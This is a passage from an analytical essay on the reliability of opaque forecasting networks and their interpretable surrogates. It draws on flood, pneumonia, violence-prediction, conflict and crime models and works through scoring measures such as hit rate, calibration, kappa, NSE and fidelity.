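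When people only partly understand the causes, a careful test is better evidence than a plausible explanation. Insisting on explanations can also lead to deaths. If an opaque network warns of 30 out of 40 floods and an interpretable model warns of 26, an agency that chooses the interpretable model leaves four more floods without a warning. The agency needs to name a benefit that justifies missing them.

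The argument is weaker where people understand the causes well, as engineers do when they design a bridge. River forecasting falls in between, because hydrologists know how water behaves but can't measure the soil under a whole basin.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, develops a general version of this view, which he calls computational reliabilism. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it tends to give true outputs. The evidence for reliability comes from outside the algorithm, much as it does for a microscope, and includes performance measures, the competence of the algorithm's developers and the standards of the scientific field.

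Durán doesn't think high accuracy is enough. He discusses a network that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with a score of about 0.95. When its developers retrained it with the labels shuffled at random, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that it hadn't simply memorised the photographs. Durán still denies that the network could justify believing someone is a criminal on the basis of their face. The strongest case for relying on tested forecasts therefore requires a good score on a test that measures the right outcome, in the conditions where people will use the model.

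Interpretable models still need to be tested. According to *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023), interpretability gives people an argument for trusting a model, but "yields clarity, not a guarantee". Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure the models work on new patients, or harder for clinicians to make good decisions with them. Testing on new patients directly addresses the first concern.

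Flood forecasts are also easy to test because the outcome is easy to define. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) argues that people need interpretability when they can't fully specify what they want from a system, as with fairness in lending, and lists aircraft collision avoidance among the systems that don't require it. Predicting whether a river will rise above a given level is similarly well defined, but a good forecasting record doesn't settle poorly defined questions, such as whom to evacuate first.

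### Scoring the warnings

Suppose a service issues one forecast a day for ten years, or 3,650 in all. The river floods on 40 of those days. The service warns of 30 of them and issues 20 false alarms.

| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 30 | 20 |
| No warning | 10 | 3,590 |

The hit rate is the share of floods that the service warned of, 30/40 = 0.75. The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings not followed by a flood, 20/50 = 0.40. An agency needs both figures because the service could raise the hit rate to 1 by issuing a warning every day, or avoid false alarms by never issuing one.

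Neither figure uses the 3,590 quiet days, because counting them would make even a service that never warned anyone look accurate. Such a service would have been right on 98.9 per cent of days, compared with 99.2 per cent for this one.

Many forecasts give a probability instead of a yes or no. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) describes an LSTM adapted from Google's operational system that combines three skewed probability curves to show how likely each flow is. Such forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as the probabilities imply. If a service gives a 30 per cent chance of flooding on 200 days, there should be floods on about 60 of them. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful, since a service could achieve it by giving the river's long-run average flood frequency every day.

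Calibration matters because agencies act on the probabilities. If an evacuation costs 1 million euros and prevents 5 million euros of harm when a flood comes, it is worth ordering, on average, whenever the chance of a flood is above 20 per cent. If floods follow only 10 per cent of the network's 20 per cent forecasts, each evacuation ordered on such a forecast costs 1 million euros and prevents an average of half a million euros of harm.

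Calibration also helps to answer a philosophical objection. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that a reliable model can still fail to give people knowledge, and compares its outputs to beliefs based on statistics. A duty forecaster might likewise complain that a good ten-year record is weak evidence about Friday. A trustworthy probability is enough to decide whether to warn people, even if the forecaster doesn't know that the river will flood. The forecaster may still have information about Friday that the network lacks.

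### Tests of deep flood forecasters

Many hydrologists have worried that a network trained on ordinary years would fail in an extreme one, and that models based on physical understanding would do better. In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) tested this on 498 US basins. They sorted years by the return period of each year's highest flow, which is the average time between flows at least that large. They trained an LSTM only on years with a return period of five years or less, then tested it on years with larger floods.

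The LSTM had a median NSE of 0.81. The Sacramento model, a traditional model calibrated on the same years, scored 0.66. The US government's National Water Model scored 0.67, even though its calibration had not excluded large floods.

The LSTM's 0.81 was higher than its score in an ordinary test (0.71), but flow varies more in wet years, which tends to raise the NSE. All the models estimated peak flows less accurately in years with large floods than in ordinary years. The LSTM underestimated the top 2 per cent of flows by a median of about 17 per cent, compared with 20 for the National Water Model and 31 for Sacramento. The National Water Model was slightly better than the LSTM on average at peaks with return periods between 25 and 100 years.

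Frame and colleagues also tested an LSTM that has to account for every millimetre of rain. They expected this constraint to help in storms larger than any in the training data, when an ordinary LSTM could fail to account for the extra water. The constrained version scored 0.77, below the unconstrained one. Their expectation was sensible, and only testing showed it was wrong, as with radical mastectomy.

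LSTMs have also done well on rivers without flow records. Frame and colleagues cite earlier work in which an LSTM was more accurate on rivers that were not in its training data than conceptual models were on rivers they had been calibrated for. In 2024, Nearing and colleagues at Google published a global model that, according to Taccari and colleagues, set a strong benchmark for reliability on such rivers.

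Frame and colleagues used records of past weather in their experiment, but a working service has to rely on weather forecasts, which contain errors. Taccari and colleagues tested their global model with forecast weather on 2,003 rivers from 2021 to 2024. They had first trained it on reconstructions of past weather and then adjusted it using real forecasts. The adjustment raised the mean NSE from −11.40 to −3.26, mainly by improving predictions for the rivers where the model had done worst, but it made predictions noticeably worse on 22.7 per cent of rivers. An agency therefore needs to test, on its own rivers, the version it will run, because the global average can improve while predictions for some rivers get worse.

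The model's accuracy also depends on how far ahead the weather is forecast. Its median NSE was 0.53 with weather forecasts made one day ahead, but fell below 0 with those made more than five days ahead, although Taccari and colleagues had adjusted the model only for one-day forecasts.

The model's false-alarm ratio was 0.15 or less for floods with return periods of up to five years and zero for rarer floods, even though a forecast counted as correct only if it got the exact day right. Taccari and colleagues link the low ratios to the model's tendency to underestimate peaks, which makes it less likely to predict severe floods. A service that correctly warned of one flood in 40 and gave no other warnings would also have a ratio of zero, so a low ratio is weak evidence of skill without the hit rate.

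These figures also depend on how the researchers defined a flood. They compared the model's forecasts with thresholds taken from its own simulations of past flows, and the observations with thresholds taken from the gauges. A model that always predicts 20 per cent too little water could therefore do well on this test. That bias is fine if the agency issues warnings using the model's own thresholds, but the agency would miss floods if it used the real height of the riverbank.

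### Rare floods and changing rivers

Severe floods are so rare that a service's record may include too few to show how reliably it warns of them. A service that warned of three out of four severe floods would have a hit rate of 0.75, the same as one that warned of 30 out of 40. But the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true hit rate would be about 0.19 to 0.99 with four floods and 0.59 to 0.87 with 40.

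Researchers can combine data from many rivers to get more cases. Frame and colleagues had 7,589 years of test data across all their basins, and 84 of those years contained a flood above the 100-year level. That count overstates the evidence somewhat, because one storm can flood several neighbouring basins.

*Hapi* (2026) tests a newer kind of network across the United States. The typical map square had no more than two floods above the 200- or 500-year level, and the best one-day-ahead forecasts of these floods came from assuming that conditions would stay the same. The levels are also uncertain because they are estimated from 44 years of data.

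Supporters of testing can reply that explanations don't add data on severe floods, since a surrogate or a readable model has to rely on the same few events. The results of Frame and colleagues give only limited support to the idea that built-in physical knowledge can make up for the missing data.

Frame and colleagues acknowledge that their return periods don't account for changes in climate or land use, and note that hydrologists have no agreed way to do this. They suggest that testing a model on floods larger than any in its training data can stand in for such changes. This is reasonable for heavier storms, but less so for a new dam or a newly paved floodplain, because these change how the river responds to the same rain.

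Continued checking after a model enters service, the usual safeguard, can be slow to reveal a problem. On a river with four floods a year, a fall in the hit rate from 0.75 to 0.5 means one extra missed flood a year, which could easily be bad luck. Explanations have a real advantage here, because an engineer who could read the model might see on the day a new dam opened that the model made no allowance for it.

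Continuing to check forecasts also requires up-to-date flow records. The shared data that Taccari and colleagues use have far fewer active stations after 2015 because many providers have not updated their records. The rivers left for recent tests tend to be large.

### When the record depends on what people did

Crime records depend partly on where police were looking, whereas a river gauge gives the same reading whether or not anyone issued a warning. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 drug offences a month. Police patrol the first heavily and record 40 of them, but record only 10 in the second. A network that predicts 40 and 10 will get a perfect score against the records, although both neighbourhoods had the same number of offences. If the police then send more patrols to the first neighbourhood, next month's records may make the forecast look even better.

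A similar problem can occur in hospitals. One network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. A doctor who used the score to decide who needed intensive care could have sent these high-risk patients home.

Supporters of testing reply that people should use a model only for the task it was tested on. The pneumonia network could predict who would die under existing care, but nobody had shown that it could decide who should get that care. Similarly, the police network predicts recorded offences, and testing whether it predicts crime would require a measure that depends less on patrols, such as a survey of victims. This reply is good in principle, but it rules out many of the uses agencies want these models for. It also requires someone to notice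 when the intended task differs from the tested one, and reading the model can make that easier.

### Violence prediction without the tests

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that experts should show that a model is reliable by validating, auditing and monitoring it, and that the public is entitled to assurance that they have done so. Experts have mostly not done this work for models that predict violence.

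*Machine learning for violence prediction*, a systematic review by Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues published in July 2026, covers 40 opaque models from 38 studies. The models predicted outcomes such as violent reoffending, partner violence and assaults by hospital patients. Only two models used recurrent networks, and the most common type was the random forest, which combines many decision trees. Only three studies included external validation, a test on data from another place or period. The reviewers judged 31 studies to be at high risk of bias, mostly because of how the studies analysed their data.

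Many of the studies had too few violent incidents for the number of variables. The guidelines the reviewers followed recommend more than 20 incidents per variable for complex models, but half of the models had fewer than ten per variable. One model of violence by hospital patients had an AUC of 0.91, but it used 67 variables and only 26 incidents. With so few incidents per variable, a flexible model can easily find patterns that exist only by chance.

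Among the few models tested externally, one that predicted violent reoffending within six months had an AUC of 0.85 in the area where its developers built it and 0.69 when they tested it in another. A two-year version fell from 0.78 to 0.68. Both models came from one of the better studies in the review, which had plenty of data and followed all the recommended procedures, so it would be unwise to assume that the untested models would do better.

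Only eight studies reported calibration. The AUC can't replace calibration, because it measures only whether a model ranks people in the right order. If a model estimated everyone's risk at twice the true figure, giving 10 per cent for 5 and 40 for 20, its AUC would be the same as if the estimates were correct, but a parole board that detained everyone above 30 per cent would detain people whose true risk was 20.

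Kozhevnikova and colleagues conclude that they can't recommend any of the 40 models for use. They note that earlier reviews found similar weaknesses in violence-prediction tools based on traditional statistics, so an agency that chose a more readable model would still need to test it.

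## What a fidelity score shows

Surrogates need testing as much as forecasters do, and the usual test is a fidelity score. This score is the main evidence that the six flood concepts describe the network. But it measures only whether the surrogate's outputs match the forecaster's. How strongly it supports an explanation depends on the formula and the cases used to calculate it.

### Measuring the match

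For yes-or-no forecasts, the simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the surrogate and its teacher give the same answer. It is misleading when one answer is rare. If a network warns of a flood on 50 days out of 3,650, a surrogate that never warns agrees with it on 98.6 per cent of days. A far better surrogate, which also warns on 50 days and shares 40 of them with the network, agrees on 99.5 per cent.

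Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the models would agree if each kept its own number of warnings but issued them on randomly chosen days. The surrogate that never warns scores 0 and the better one scores 0.80.

Kazhdan and colleagues don't report kappa for MEME's copy of the hospital network, but it can be estimated from their other figures. The network predicted death for 96 per cent of the patients for whom the tree surrogate did, and the surrogate predicted death for 81 per cent of the patients for whom the network did. Overall agreement was 87.5 per cent, so the network must have predicted death for about 56 per cent of all patients and the surrogate for about 47 per cent. Chance agreement is then about 50 per cent and kappa about 0.75. The disagreements were also uneven. The surrogate predicted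 survival for 19 per cent of the patients for whom the network predicted death, but death for only about 4 per cent of those for whom the network predicted survival.

For forecasts of an amount, researchers use either the NSE, with the teacher's forecasts in place of the observations, or R². R² can mean either the same formula as the NSE or the squared correlation, which ignores errors of scale. If the teacher forecasts flows of 100, 200 and 300 and the surrogate returns 50, 100 and 150, the squared correlation is a perfect 1 but the NSE is −0.75.

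Pooling rivers can also raise a score. Suppose the network forecasts 8, 10 and 12 for a small river and 98, 100 and 102 for a large one, and the surrogate always returns 10 for the first and 100 for the second. Its NSE on each river is 0 because it misses every daily change. Its NSE on the six pooled forecasts is 0.999 because nearly all the variation is between the two rivers. This probably partly explains why the flood surrogate of Levinkopf and colleagues scores 0.88 on pooled rivers but a median of 0.70 on individual ones. For an agency responsible for a single river, that river's own score is the relevant one.

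The threshold for a good score is also hard to determine. Levinkopf and colleagues count a river as a success if its fidelity is above 0.7, which hydrological guidelines rate as "good" or better. Those guidelines are for comparing models with rivers, where measurement errors and unobserved soils limit how accurate any model can be. A network's forecasts come from a fixed formula, so a copy could in principle match them exactly, which makes 0.7 a lenient standard.

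### Who is right when the models disagree

Fidelity alone doesn't show which model is right when the two differ. With only two possible answers, one of them must be, so it takes just three percentages to work out the split. The hospital network was right about 85.5 per cent of patients, the tree surrogate was right about 79.7 per cent, and they agreed on 87.5 per cent. For 2,000 patients, that gives:

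| | Surrogate right | Surrogate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 1,527 | 183 |
| Network wrong | 67 | 223 |

The models disagree about 250 patients, or 12.5% of the total. The network makes 1,710 correct predictions and the surrogate 1,594, a difference of 116. Since this difference must come from the disputed patients, the network is correct for 183 of them (about 9.2% of all patients) and the surrogate for 67.

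The network is wrong about 13 per cent of the patients on whom the models agree and 27 per cent of those on whom they disagree, so a doctor could treat disagreement as a reason to look at the patient again. Agreement is only limited reassurance, because the surrogate repeats 223 of the network's 290 errors. Each of those 223 patients would get a wrong prediction and an explanation supporting it.

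All of this assumes that the three percentages refer to the same patients, which the MEME paper doesn't confirm. Kazhdan and colleagues scored the surrogates only on patients about whom the network was confident. If the 85.5 per cent comes from a wider group, the network was probably more accurate than that on the confident cases. Its accuracy on those cases was at most 92.2 per cent, which it would reach if it was right every time the two models disagreed (the surrogate's 79.7 plus the 12.5 points of disagreement). The figure of 9.2 points is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

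Other surrogates lose much less accuracy. Craven's exchange-rate tree disagreed with its network on about a fifth of days, a worse match than the hospital surrogate's. But the tree and the network were almost equally accurate, so each must have been right on about half of the days they disagreed.

### How little fidelity fixes accuracy

When the forecast is a quantity, the network and its surrogate can both be wrong by different amounts. Suppose a river gauge measures a flow of 100 cubic metres per second and the network had forecast 130. A surrogate that forecasts 110 and one that forecasts 150 are equally faithful, since each differs from the network by 20, but the first differs from the measured flow by 10 and the second by 50.

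The same can happen over a whole record. Let e be the network's error on a given day and d the difference between the surrogate and the network. The surrogate's own error is then e + d, and its mean square is

mean of e² + mean of d² + 2 × mean of (e × d)

If a network has an accuracy of 0.60, its surrogate has a fidelity of 0.70, and the network's forecasts vary as much as the river does, then the first term is 0.40 and the second is 0.30, in units of that variance. The third can be anywhere from −0.69 to +0.69. It is negative if the surrogate tends to depart from the network toward the river's actual values, and positive if it tends to depart away from them.

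| The surrogate's departures from the network | Its mean squared error | Its accuracy (NSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Always offset the network's errors, in proportion | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Are unrelated to the network's errors | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Always add to the network's errors, in proportion | 1.39 | −0.39 |

The extremes are very unlikely. Distillation leaves out the observed flows, so the surrogate has no information to correct the network's individual mistakes. A simple surrogate may still smooth out some of the network's noise, which would put it above 0.30.

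I took 0.60 and 0.70 from the medians that Levinkopf and colleagues report, but only as an illustration, not to estimate their surrogate's accuracy. The fidelity median covers only high-flow days, they don't specify which days the network's accuracy covers, and the two medians may come from different rivers. They could measure the surrogate's accuracy by scoring it against the gauge records they already have. Its accuracy matters most if someone wants to forecast with it, but also matters when officials present its concepts to the public as the causes of a flood.

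### Students that could match and don't

A surrogate can get a low fidelity score because its training failed, even if it is complex enough to copy its teacher. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers to copy others. The students' predictions often differed considerably from the teachers', even when the student had the same design as the teacher and could in principle have copied it exactly. They attribute much of the gap to optimisation, meaning that the training procedure failed to find the matching solution. They also found that a closer match didn't always make the student more accurate.

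Something similar may explain why the unconstrained neural decoder matched the flood LSTM less closely than the readable one did. An agency that gets a poor score should therefore try training the copy longer, or on more cases labelled by the network, before concluding that the network is too complicated for a readable copy.

### Copies of working forecast systems

The next three surrogates copy systems built for practical forecasting. Each system is an ensemble, which combines the forecasts of many models, so these surrogates are better evidence on how to judge fidelity than on how closely a surrogate can copy a single recurrent network.

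ViEWS's *Forecasting fatalities* (2022) describes an early-warning system that forecasts deaths in armed conflict across Africa and the Middle East for each of the next 36 months. The system is an ensemble drawn from a pool of 48 models, most of them based on decision trees. To interpret it, its developers fitted surrogates called generalised additive models, which add up a separate smooth curve for each input. A surrogate with a single input, the number of conflict deaths in the latest month of data, accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in the forecasts six months ahead and about 87 per cent at 36 months. Another surrogate, which used a democracy score and the infant mortality rate, accounted for about 17 per cent.

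Conflict data make a score of 91 per cent easier to reach than it looks, though it is still remarkable for one input. Between 1990 and 2020, 87.5 per cent of country-months had no recorded deaths from fighting that involved a government, and most months with deaths followed other months with deaths. A surrogate can match much of the ensemble's output just by forecasting that peaceful countries will stay peaceful and wars will continue. The developers also seem to have scored each surrogate on the same forecasts they fitted it to, which tends to inflate the score, though only slightly for a model with one or two inputs.

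The remaining 9 per cent may include what an early-warning service most needs to explain. A surrogate whose only input is recent deaths shows little more than that wars continue. It gives the same forecast for every country with the same number of recent deaths, so it can't explain why the ensemble rates one peaceful country as more dangerous than another. The developers name Guinea, Sierra Leone, South Sudan, Zambia and Zimbabwe as countries with relatively high forecasts despite little recent violence. The second surrogate is more informative about such countries. It forecasts more deaths where infant mortality is higher, and the most for countries that score about 0.2 for democracy, roughly Ethiopia's level at the time. But it misses most of the variation in the ensemble's forecasts, so an analyst has to choose between a close copy and a more informative one.

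For this reason, it helps to compare a surrogate with a naive rule as well as with the average forecast, which scores zero on the NSE. If a rule based on last month's deaths scores 0.91, an elaborate surrogate that scores 0.93 reduces the rule's squared error by only 22 per cent. For rivers, the natural rule would be that tomorrow's flow will equal today's.

Researchers had a more practical reason to build a simplified copy of the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble, which needed forecasts from many research groups and a team to coordinate them. They identified typical properties of the ensemble's forecasts and designed a small model to reproduce them, rather than distilling the model from the ensemble's outputs. They ran it in real time for six months in 2022, forecasting cases one to four weeks ahead in several countries. This is a demanding test because nobody could adjust the copy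 to fit forecasts that the ensemble had not yet made.

Zhao and Ma (2025), in *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, built a surrogate for an ensemble that forecast 28 days of sales for 70 departments of Walmart stores. The surrogate used LightGBM, a form of gradient-boosted trees, which they explained with SHAP. Their charts show a close match between the surrogate and the ensemble, but the paper gives no overall score. The match was worse for departments with less regular sales, and much worse as sales approached random noise. The ensemble's forecasts were also less accurate in these cases. If the same pattern holds for rivers, the most erratic ones will have the worst forecasts and explanations.

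Zhao and Ma worked with whole departments partly because sales at that level are fairly predictable. By their measure, 66 of the 70 departments were more regular than noise, compared with 496 of the 3,049 individual products. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how well a surrogate would copy forecasts for individual products.

### The same forecast for different reasons

Two models can reach the same forecasts from different inputs, so Levinkopf and colleagues are wrong to write that training the surrogate on the LSTM's forecasts "ensures strict fidelity to the LSTM's internal reasoning".

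Suppose a network's forecast for a basin depends linearly on soil moisture and on nothing else, while a surrogate uses only the past month's rain. If rain and soil moisture were perfectly correlated, the surrogate could match the network exactly. If their correlation were 0.95, its fidelity could still reach 0.95², or about 0.90. A surrogate can therefore score well above the flood surrogate's 0.70 without using the input that determines the network's forecast.

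Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, observe that models often achieve nearly identical predictive performance while relying on different features. Their observation is about accuracy, but it also applies to fidelity, because several surrogates of the same network can have equal fidelity and give different reasons. A developer with a stake in the explanation could publish the surrogate with the most acceptable reasons.

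In the retail study, Zhao and Ma deliberately made some of the surrogate's inputs different from the ensemble's. They gave it inputs that people can easily understand, such as the month and rolling averages of sales, and fewer individual past sales figures than such ensembles typically use. Suppose the ensemble forecast high sales next Friday because of sales on each of the last ten Fridays. The surrogate might reach the same forecast from the day of the week and a rolling average, and SHAP would then attribute the forecast to inputs that the ensemble never used.

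Zhao and Ma also tested the explanations separately from the forecasts. They added an artificial price effect of known size to the sales data, retrained the surrogate, and found a correlation of 0.961 between the SHAP values for price and the true effect. This is better evidence than a fidelity score because it checks the surrogate's reason for a forecast and not just the forecast. Zhao and Ma acknowledge that the test covers only one input with a simple effect. The correlation would also still be 0.961 if the surrogate had halved every effect. And because the test compared the SHAP values with price's effect on sales, it doesn't show whether they reflect how much the ensemble relied on price.

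The more direct approach is to test the teacher. The ViEWS developers took a simple average of all their models, left out one model at a time, and measured how the error changed. Seven of the models built around conflict history improved the average at every lead time, while those built only around democracy and development data mostly made it worse. This supports the one-input surrogate's account much better than the 91 per cent does, because it tests the forecasting models themselves. Hydrologists could similarly raise soil moisture in the flood LSTM's inputs, keep rainfall the same, and check whether the forecast and the wet-soil concept both respond. They would have to keep the changes small, or the inputs would describe conditions that can't occur.

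Rescaling the explanation can also hide a mismatch between the surrogate's forecast and the ensemble's. Zhao and Ma describe an optional adjustment that multiplies every SHAP contribution by the same factor so that the total matches the ensemble's forecast. Suppose the baseline flow is 100 and the surrogate forecasts 180, attributing 50 units to rain and 30 to snowmelt, while the ensemble forecasts 300. The factor is 200/80 = 2.5, so the display now attributes 125 units to rain and 75 to snowmelt. The sum is right, but the ensemble may have added the extra 120 units because of saturated soil, which the display doesn't show. Zhao and Ma call the adjustment a patch that "lacks any theoretical support". A flood agency would do better to show the forecaster both figures, 180 and 300.

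### When conditions change

A fidelity score is an average over the cases in a test set, so it can change when the cases change, even if both models stay the same. In the earlier example, the network uses soil moisture and the surrogate uses rain. If both inputs are on a scale where they are normally equal, a month of rain at 100 after a long drought might raise soil moisture only to 40. A network that forecasts one unit of flow for each unit of soil moisture would then forecast 40, and its surrogate, which applies the same rule to rain, would forecast 100. The two models' forecasts had matched in every ordinary year because rain and soil moisture had moved together.

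The flood surrogate's forecast for a basin can never exceed the highest of its six fixed levels. In the steep example basin, that level was 195, for a flash flood. If the LSTM forecast 400 for an unprecedented storm, the surrogate would return at most 195, however good its earlier score. Levinkopf and colleagues tested the surrogate on the three years after its training data, but those years may contain few such storms on the same rivers. A larger test set would help but could still miss failures. The email-address network passed all its tests, but a targeted search then took only seconds to find strings on which it failed.

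A concept model's accuracy can vary widely under new conditions. In *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier called ConceptTime to diagnose faults under one operating condition, then used it unchanged under another. Over twelve such transfers, its accuracy averaged 68 per cent and ranged from 30 to 99 per cent. Retraining only the last stage, which turns concepts into answers, on 5 per cent of the labels from the new condition raised the average to 91 per cent, so the concepts had largely remained useful. ConceptTime has no teacher, so these figures don't measure fidelity, but they suggest that in a surrogate built in the same two stages, the step from concepts to answers may fail before the concepts do.

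### When outputs become inputs

Errors can also build up over time if each output of the surrogate affects the next, as in MEME. During training, each MEME classifier starts from the cluster the network was actually in, but in use it starts from the cluster the surrogate predicted at the previous step. One mistake can therefore send the next set of readings to the wrong classifier.

If the surrogate got each hourly step right 98 per cent of the time and never recovered from a mistake, it would still be on the right path for only 38 per cent of patients (0.98⁴⁸) after 48 hours. In practice, later readings can return it to the right path. The reported agreement of 87.5 per cent is for the prediction at the end of the 48 hours, so it includes any errors that have built up by then. It does not show how well the surrogate would do on a patient monitored for a week.

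With numerical forecasts, the growth depends on how much of yesterday's error survives. If the surrogate makes a new error of 2 units every day and multiplies the error it inherits by L, the total after n days is

2 × (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

With L = 0.5, the total stays below 4. After ten days, it is 20 with L = 1 and about 32 with L = 1.1. A surrogate that keeps its own record of water in the basin could show the first two patterns in the same year, because an error in the water near the surface would fade within days, while an error in the snowpack would last until spring.

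Agreement on single steps can therefore poorly predict agreement over a season. Similarly, the tree that could balance a pole and the one that couldn't differed only slightly in single-step agreement. Researchers should let the surrogate run on its own outputs and score it at each lead time that people rely on. The flood surrogate of Levinkopf and colleagues avoids the problem because it gets a new hidden state from the LSTM for every forecast.

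### Proving that two models match

The strongest assurance would be a proof that the surrogate and the network agree on every permitted input. Vidal and Ferry survey methods from combinatorial optimisation, which searches large structured sets of possibilities for the best one. Some of these methods can prove that nothing better exists, and one of their uses is to compress a model without changing its behaviour. A solver could compare a surrogate with its network by searching for permitted weather on which the two forecasts differ by more than 10 cubic metres per second. It would either find an example or prove that there is none.

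Such a proof would also answer the objection about correlated inputs, provided that the permitted inputs include unusual combinations, such as a month of rain with dry soil. Two models that give the same forecast even for these combinations must respond to rain and soil moisture in the same way, which agreement on ordinary weather doesn't guarantee.

The difficulty is partly computational. Many of these problems are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Vidal and Ferry report that better algorithms and hardware have made solvers for one common type of problem between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. The problem would still be very hard for a flood-forecasting LSTM that updates 256 numbers 365 times.

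However, most readable surrogates are not equivalent to their teachers, so equivalence cannot be proved for them. A median fidelity of 0.70 means that the flood surrogate's forecasts differ from the LSTM's on the high-flow days it was built to explain. Exact equivalence is a realistic aim when the copy is a slightly reduced version of the original, but such a copy may be no easier to read. For simple surrogates, it may be possible to prove something narrower, such as that the surrogate never forecasts a flow below the riverbank when the network forecasts one at least 20 per cent above it. A duty forecaster would learn more about Friday's warning from that guarantee than from an average over thousands of rivers.

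### Reporting fidelity by type of case

Breaking a fidelity score down by type of case can reveal failures that the overall score hides. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) warn in *Context-Adaptive Inference* that a single model can fit the data well overall and still fail systematically in a subgroup, especially when another group dominates the data. Suppose a surrogate agrees with a flood network on 912 of 950 ordinary days but on only 30 of the 50 days when the forecast is close to the warning level. Overall agreement is 94.2 per cent, but it falls to 60 per cent on the days close to the warning level, when someone has to make a difficult decision.

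For a river forecaster, the useful groups would include forecasts near the warning level, each season, each lead time, and the largest floods. False alarms and missed floods should also have their own scores. Levinkopf and colleagues report how many rivers score above 0.7 and examine the ones below 0, but they don't report scores for different kinds of flood.

Fidelity scores from small groups of cases are uncertain. If the surrogate agrees with the network in 30 of 50 cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 72 per cent. But nobody can test a forecaster's accuracy on a hundred extreme floods until the floods have happened, whereas a fidelity test needs no outcomes, only the network's forecasts to compare with the surrogate's. Researchers can run a thousand simulated storms through both models in an afternoon. The storms have to be realistic, and the results would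 show only how well the surrogate copies the network, whose own forecasts for such storms may be badly wrong.

### Warnings for individual forecasts

Even a detailed breakdown gives only averages, but the duty forecaster has to judge a single forecast. If the network and the surrogate both run every day, the simplest warning is the gap between their outputs. An agency could withhold the surrogate's reasons whenever that gap exceeds a set limit. This would catch a surrogate that returns 180 when the network forecasts 300, but not one that returns 300 for the wrong reasons.

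Zhao and Ma suggest marking explanations as doubtful when the history of a series is about as regular as random noise of the same length. Their measure of regularity gives one value for the whole series, so it can identify an erratic river but not an unusual week on a normally regular one.

ConceptTime produces a score for each new input. It first trains a small forecasting model to predict the next value in a series, together with how uncertain that prediction is. It then cuts the series into segments, placing the cuts where the actual values were most surprising given the predictions. It describes each segment by statistics such as the average prediction and the size of the errors, and groups similar segments into 8 to 32 clusters, which serve as the concepts. The centre of a cluster is called its prototype. For a new input with K segments, the score is

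F = exp(−(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K) / (K × τ))

where each d is the distance from a segment to its nearest prototype and τ is the median distance in the training data. An input that matches the prototypes exactly scores 1. One whose segments all lie at the median distance scores exp(−1), or about 0.37, and the score falls towards 0 as the segments move further from any known concept.

Abeywickrama and colleagues' fidelity score measures how well the model's existing concepts can describe the input, not how closely a surrogate matches a teacher. In one test, they added random noise to recordings from motion sensors and measured how well the score distinguished the noisy recordings from the originals. Its AUC rose from 0.86 with mild noise to 0.99 with the strongest, while the classifier's confidence in its own answers was little better than chance. Random noise is easier to recognise than, say, heavy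 rain on unusually dry ground, where each input is normal and only the combination is strange.

A flood surrogate could use the same idea, since the method behind the six concepts also produces clusters with centres. A forecast whose SHAP values lie far from all six centres probably doesn't fit any of the six names well, even though the encoder's probabilities still add up to 1. The agency would have to calculate SHAP values for every new forecast, which the surrogate otherwise makes unnecessary.

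Averaging the distances could hide the event that matters most. Suppose a year of weather has 20 segments and the median distance is 2. If every segment lies at that distance, the score is 0.37. If one segment is an unprecedented storm at a distance of 12 and the rest are ordinary, the score falls only to 0.29, the same as if every segment were very slightly unusual. A flood agency would want a warning based on the largest distance as well as the average.

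## How much accuracy an interpretable forecaster gives up

A flood agency would not need a surrogate if a readable model could forecast the river as well as the LSTM does. Rudin expects that such a model often exists. Researchers have tested this by comparing simple and complex models on the same data, mostly for crime, reoffending and armed conflict. The readable models were usually almost as accurate, although some models described as interpretable are much easier to read than others.

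### Crime in Newark and Dallas

Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana (2026), in *From Data to Action*, divided Newark, New Jersey, into 555 squares about 300 metres wide and predicted whether each would have at least one crime of a given type in a given month. The inputs included recent crime in and around the square, census data, local businesses and the weather.

Three of the models had size limits. The lasso, a regression that drops less useful inputs, could have up to ten coefficients, FasterRisk up to ten items on a scorecard with whole-number points, and SIRUS up to ten rules. The larger models were XGBoost, which here combined 500 decision trees, and an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results.

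The table gives each model's AUC, which here is its chance of ranking a random square and month with a crime above one without.

| | Assault and homicide | Burglary | Robbery | Theft | Vehicle theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| XGBoost | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Lasso, ten coefficients | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| FasterRisk, ten items | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
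| SIRUS, ten rules | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Average of the past six months | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

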